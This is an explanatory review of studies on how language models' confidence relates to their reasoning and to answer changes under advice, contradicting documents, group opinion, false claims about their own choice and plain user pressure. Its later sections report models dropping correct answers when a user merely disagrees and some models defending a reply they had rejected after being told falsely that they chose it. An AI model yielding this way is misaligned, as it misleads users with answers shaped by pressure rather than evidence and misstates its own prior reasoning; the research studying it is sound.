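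To find what usually causes an answer, an experimenter has to remove the text without adding a contrary message. The forced choices in the grid experiment do this for the later reasoning. When the researchers cut a trace at or after its commitment point, the agent preferred the same move, so it didn't need the second half of a typical trace to choose that move. The first half probably mattered, since the agent's preference changed a great deal while it was writing that part. For option scores, an experimenter could replace the numbers with blanks and check whether each individual answer stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports a rougher version of this test, in which accuracy didn't change.

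### Reasoning raises confidence, even in wrong answers

Reasoning also affects a model's confidence in its answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU. The models answered once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Every model had higher average token confidence in its chosen option after reasoning. Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, although the right answers started with higher confidence and so had less room to rise.

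Reasoning can change the answer as well as the confidence, so the researchers looked separately at questions on which a model chose the same option both times. On these questions, the calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o's error fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning also made the model more accurate.

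The likely explanation is that a trace usually argues for one option, which makes that option's letter a more probable next token. But confidence can rise even when the argument doesn't support the chosen answer. On a question about which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, the model wrote that all four were symptoms, then chose bradycardia, the correct answer, with about 10 points more confidence than when it had answered directly.

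Later findings on stated confidence are more favourable to reasoning. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models were better calibrated. Xi and colleagues cite the same work but conclude that reasoning only reduces overconfidence. In their own tests, Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering and got 6.6% of a set of difficult factual questions right, yet its stated scores had a calibration error of 0.66. These results don't contradict the MMLU experiment, which measured token confidence. By the end of a trace, the model can give the answer's letter a probability near 1 simply because the trace has already named it, while its stated score can still reflect doubts raised earlier in the trace.

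Irrelevant text can raise stated confidence too. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with a second problem. With the added text, the models wrote up to 74% less reasoning than when the same problems appeared alone. This sometimes did little harm, but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 78.3% to 57.6% with the Shakespeare. In a closer analysis, Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to its first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while its reasoning after that answer, where it would normally check its work, shrank by 36%.

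They then held the reasoning fixed. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written when given only a mathematics problem, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model to state its confidence. It gave the top rating to 62.0% of the traces with no added text, 68.0% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text and 90.4% with about 16,000. The extra text must therefore have changed how the model rated the same reasoning.

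The extra text also made the model stop reasoning sooner. When it continued nearly finished traces, it ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The model had not written a score in these continuations, so a high score can't have made it stop. The irrelevant text apparently raised the stated confidence and reduced the checking, either separately or through a shared internal state.

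The researchers took traces that Gemma 4 31B had written for Olympiad problems with the Shakespeare in its context, and added a sentence telling it to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still there, and to 71.8% when they removed it. Unlike the sentences added in the grid experiment, this one favoured no particular answer, so any new answer had to come from the model's own rechecking.

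### Training the score can change the reasoning

Training a model only to state a confidence score can change its reasoning. Jang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each school mathematics problem and used the percentage that were correct as the target score, so a problem the model solved four times out of ten had a target of 40. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B to write that number after answering, without directly training the reasoning or the answers.

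Llama's replies grew from 227 to 289 tokens on average, and its accuracy on new problems of the same kind rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. About 20% of its replies included self-checking, such as a recalculation, up from under 1.5%. Self-checking was most common, and replies were longest, when Llama's stated confidence was low.

Practice at writing a number was not enough to produce the change; the scores also had to be informative. Training with random targets gave accuracy 2.1 points lower and replies 49 tokens shorter than training with the real ones, which puts both close to where they started.

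The score came after the answer, so it couldn't have prompted the extra checking in the same reply. The training must have changed something in the model that affects both its reasoning and its scores. This probably also explains why editing the scores barely affected accuracy in Xi and colleagues' study. They trained their model on complete replies with the reasoning and answers kept fixed, while Jang and colleagues left the reasoning free to change.

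When the researchers moved the request for a confidence score to the start of the prompt, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and it fell sharply unless they added a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. They describe this change as asking for confidence before the reasoning, but their published template still places the score after the answer. The result may therefore be better evidence about the effect of requesting a score early than of giving one early.

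When the trained Llama model stated low confidence, Jang and colleagues also told it that its score was low and asked it to try another approach. Accuracy rose by 55 points on the 143 problems it had rated 10 for confidence, and by 21 points on the 29 it had rated 30. Most of the first answers to these problems were wrong, so almost any second attempt could have improved accuracy considerably. A fair comparison would let the model retry the same problems without mentioning the score.

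## When advice, challenges or documents override a confident answer

Text from someone else, such as a user's objection, another model's advice or a document, can change a model's answer, just as edits to its own reasoning can. If a model answers A with 80% confidence and then switches to B after reading such text, it may have failed to use its stated confidence, or the text may have justified the switch. To tell which, we need to know how much the text should have changed its confidence.

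### How far new evidence should move an answer

Suppose a model is 80% confident in A on a two-option question, and a source that is right 70% of the time picks B. If A is correct, the source had a 30% chance of picking B. If B is correct, it had a 70% chance. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the model's original confidence:

P(A is correct) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

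The model should become less confident but still answer A. If the source were right 90% of the time, the model's confidence in A would fall to 31%, and it should switch to B. With two options and one source, the model should switch only if the source's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. A source that is right 50% of the time is guessing, so its advice should not change the model's confidence.

If the 70% source had picked A instead, confidence should have risen to 90%. Disagreement therefore lowers a confident model's confidence more (17 points) than agreement raises it (10 points), even when the model weighs both correctly.

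The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the model should raise or lower its confidence less in response to the source. By this standard, messages that can change a model's answer differ greatly in how much of a change in confidence they justify.

| What the model receives | Evidence about the right answer | When switching is justified |
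|---|---|---|
| Advice from a source of known accuracy | Yes | When the source is more reliable than the model is confident |
| A document | Yes, depending on its reliability | Mostly when the model hardly knows the fact |
| Several independent opinions | Yes, and they add up | When together they outweigh the model's own evidence |
| A user's bare opinion that another option is better | Usually a little | When the model was nearly undecided |
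| A false claim about which option the model chose | None | Never |
| A request to think again | Little or none | When rechecking turns up an error |

### Advice from a second model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared models' responses to advice with those Bayes' rule prescribes. In their main experiments, they used Gemma 3 12B's token confidence, after calibrating it. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second prompt, they gave it another language model's answer and accuracy and asked for a final choice. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

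The researchers varied whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer, and they varied its stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike people, who remember what they chose, a language model has no access to an earlier answer that is missing from its context. The researchers could therefore measure Gemma's initial confidence without that measurement affecting the final choice.

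When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 85.0% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. When the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed a first answer that was shown. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

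Gemma usually still checked the question when the prompt showed its earlier answer, rather than just copying that answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The bias toward the earlier answer also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it is unlikely that Gemma just favors text in its context over facts it has to recall.

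The persistence disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma's final answer then differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that Gemma keeps an answer because it appears to be its own. But ignoring the other model's answer wasn't fully rational either, since a similar model's answer should usually be some evidence of what is correct.

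Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence improves calibration by up to 26%, without any retraining.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. With its first answer hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required when the adviser disagreed, but rose only 1.10 times as far when the adviser agreed. Disagreement should shift a confident model's confidence by more points than agreement does, and these ratios already account for that.

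The size of the error is easiest to see in the confidence Gemma needed to keep its answer more than half the time when the adviser disagreed:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the worked example, a model with 80% confidence should keep its answer against a 70% adviser. Gemma would usually have switched. It treated an adviser that was only guessing as if it were right 77% of the time. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same dataset as Gemma, which makes shared mistakes more likely and is a reason to discount the advice further.

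Many of these overrides were unjustified, but they still depended on Gemma's confidence. Gemma nearly always switched its answer when its confidence was below the thresholds, and abruptly became resistant to switching above them.

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer is in the prompt, so both biases operate at once and partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was shown, Gemma ended up about 9 points more confident in that answer than Bayes' rule allowed. When the answer was hidden, it ended up 30 points less confident than the rule implied. The same model can therefore look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether the prompt includes its earlier answer.

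Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with answers they could see. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because its token probabilities weren't available. Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 with the same two main conclusions.

### Advice from professors, dogs and malicious strangers

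Later work suggests that a suggested answer sways models somewhat, whatever its source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" to four-option exam questions. It tested three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, that reasoned before answering. It measured confidence as the share of 200 to 500 repeated runs in which a model gave each answer, not as stated or token confidence.

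For Qwen and Gemma, a suggestion attributed to a dog added at least 2 to the average log-odds of the suggested option. A shift of 2 would raise an option from 20% to about 65%. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift was still about 0.44, which would raise the same option to 28%.

The researchers also stated how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion should change the log-odds of the suggested option by

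ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

This is zero when *r* is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative below that. Yet both models moved towards the suggested option even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased the shift by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

The models did better at accounting for their original leanings. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should add the same amount to an option's log-odds whether the option starts at 20% or 80%, and the models' average shift in log-odds was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. They erred mainly in how much weight they gave the suggestion, and it is not yet known whether much larger models do the same.

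Bad advice can hurt a model's performance even when the model has all the information it needs to ignore the advice. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models navigate 96 maps with the full map and all rewards visible. Compared with no advice, misleading advice lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Opposing arguments don't always lower confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters' stated confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% to 83.3% as they faced opposing arguments, although both sides can't have a better than even chance of winning. Something like the choice-supportive bias may contribute, since a debater's own arguments remain in its context. However, the debaters were rating their chances of winning rather than the truth of an answer.

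A confidence figure also doesn't always determine how much a model should resist new evidence. After 8 heads in 10 tosses or 800 in 1,000, a reasonable estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads is about 80%, but ten tails in a row should change the estimate based on 10 tosses far more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models on predictions of this kind, which concern rates rather than single facts. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of past outcomes counted for as much as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it covered 8 outcomes or 64. These models could therefore make a reasonable prediction without properly weighing the evidence behind it.

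### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Documents rarely come with an accuracy figure, so the model has to judge their reliability. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. In the main condition, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer, and the user then reported a source with a different answer. For example, the model had answered that Gus Trikonis directed a film, and the source listed David Nutter as the director. The model reasoned step by step, stated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

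The source was always wrong, but following it was not always unreasonable. A model that barely recognises a film has little reason to trust its memory over a source that names the director. Stated confidence did reflect this difference:

| Final answer | Mean rating, obscure subjects | Mean rating, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the document | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| Neither, including hedged answers | 3.70 | 4.42 |
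| Resisted the document | 4.42 | 4.84 |

For obscure subjects in the main condition, each one-point drop in the rating multiplied the odds of following the document by about 1.6. Within this group, how well known the subject was did not predict the choice. Ratings were slightly higher when the model already knew the fact, but whether it knew the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

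Across all conditions, the correlation between stated confidence and following the document was much weaker, between −0.16 and −0.23 for six of the eight models and close to zero for the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures include a condition in which the models had to answer from the document alone. In that condition, they followed the document about 98% of the time, and their ratings reflected confidence in the document rather than in their own knowledge. Without that condition, and for obscure subjects only, the correlation was −0.73 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for Claude.

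The document-only condition is a more likely explanation for Claude's near-zero result than the third condition, which Jeripity Venkata gives as the cause. In the third condition, the prompt told models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, but Claude often followed the document with high confidence. The −0.59 already includes this condition, so it can't be the main reason the link disappeared.

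The study can't show that the rating influenced the choice. Every reply gave the reasoning first, then the rating, then the answer, so the model may have settled on an answer while reasoning and then rated it. The scale was also coarse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 5 in 91% of its responses, so its ratings do little to distinguish firm beliefs from weak ones. The main analyses leave out replies that matched neither answer, which made up 22% to 51% of the replies about obscure subjects, depending on the model.

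A model's reasoning was a poor substitute for its confidence rating. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under another. The two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar (0.78 on a similarity scale) as those from cases where the answer stayed the same (0.82). For example, Claude recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only one of those times. Its confidence was 4 both times, so the rating can't explain the reversal either.

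### Going along with a group

Several opinions can justify an override even when one would not be enough. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested whether models combine multiple opinions correctly. Nine models received one clue of their own and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated reliability. They then chose between two options and stated their confidence from 50 to 100. The reliability was 66.7% in a medical scenario, 55% in a legal one and 70% in an investment one.

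The models picked the better-supported option in 85% to 100% of trials, and their stated confidence rose with the evidence. In the medical scenario, for instance, it averaged 66%, 77% and 86% when the correct figures were 67%, 80% and 89%. Most of the switching towards the group was therefore justified.

The legal scenario was the exception. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the models weighted each adviser at about 1.55 and their own clue at 0.81. When the clue and the advisers cancelled out, they sided with their clue only 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical scenario and 61% in the investment one. The paper concludes that high uncertainty makes models rely too heavily on the group, much as social pressure affects people.

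The data don't fully support that conclusion. Each level of reliability came with a different scenario, so the legal setting could have caused the difference. The error was also small in absolute terms, since a weight of 1.55 at a reliability of 55% amounts to treating an adviser as right about 58% of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, siding with the advisers is as justified as siding with the clue.

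### False claims about the model's choice, and open pressure

Some messages contain no evidence about the answer. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose between two options, the experimenter secretly swaps their choice, and many then defend the option they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version of this experiment on fifteen language models. Each model compared two chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. The user then calmly said the model had chosen the other reply ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked for more detail. Wu did not measure stated or token confidence.

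Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had picked response B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps. After the false claim, it argued that A was better and called B a confusing tangent. A model can avoid this error just by checking what it wrote earlier.

Open pressure was much more effective. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false claim.) Most of these models had corrected the false claim, so they could evidently identify their own choice, but they usually gave it up when the user disagreed.

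A user's opinion is some evidence about which of two replies is more helpful, because helpfulness partly depends on what the user wants. But preferences changed in more than 90% of trials, with no reason offered, which suggests that many of the models would have given way however strong their preference was. Giving way is harder to defend on a factual question, as when Pal and colleagues had a user tell the model, without argument, that its answer was wrong.

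Wu also removed the explanation from the model's first reply, leaving only the letter of its choice. This significantly increased acceptance of the false claim in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its choice was still in the conversation. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time, and one model's acceptance rate fell. Wu describes detection of the false claim as shallow text matching, which may fit the four models but not the six.

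The models were more likely to accept the false claim when Wu classed their first preference as weak, meaning that it disagreed with the human label for that pair of replies. This is not a result about confidence, because a model could have been very confident in a preference that disagreed with the label.

### Being asked to think again

Simply asking a model to reconsider is a mild challenge, since it doesn't suggest another answer. Pawitan and Holmes tried this on three models from 2024, using two-option questions about causes and about logical fallacies. After the first answer, the user wrote "Please think again carefully".

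| Questions | Model | Answers changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | GPT-4o | 17% | 67% | 66% |
| Causes | GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 70% | 60% |
| Causes | Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 68% | 45% |
| Fallacies | GPT-4o | 18% | 62% | 66% |
| Fallacies | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 66% | 45% |
| Fallacies | Mistral Large 2 | 98% | 68% | 33% |

On a two-option question, changing a wrong answer makes it right and changing a right answer makes it wrong, so a model that changes nearly every answer ends up with an accuracy close to its original error rate. On the fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its wrong answers but abandoned 83% of its right ones. A user who asked it to reconsider only after mistakes would think it was excellent at correcting itself.

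Pawitan and Holmes found some of the clearest unjustified overrides of stated confidence. When asked for its confidence in a separate session, GPT-4 Turbo rated all its answers to the fallacy questions at 100, yet it changed 88% of them when asked to think again. On the questions about causes, Mistral changed 84% of the answers it had rated at 95 or more. Token probability was a better guide than stated confidence, as the models were more likely to keep answers with a higher token probability, but they still often changed answers with a probability of around 0.9. All the prompts asked for brief replies, which left the models little room to find a real error.

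The models changed fewer answers when the user explained that double-checking was routine than after the simple request, and fewer still when the user asked for a confidence score before giving that explanation. On the questions about causes, Mistral kept 13% of its answers after the simple request, but 98% after it had stated a score and received the explanation.

Stating a score therefore seems to have made the models less likely to change their answers, but how high the score was did not always matter. GPT-4o kept 97% of the answers it had rated at 95 or more and 99% of those it had rated lower, although it changed too few answers for a large difference to appear. GPT-4 Turbo kept 72% of the answers it had rated at 95 or more, but only 39% of the rest.
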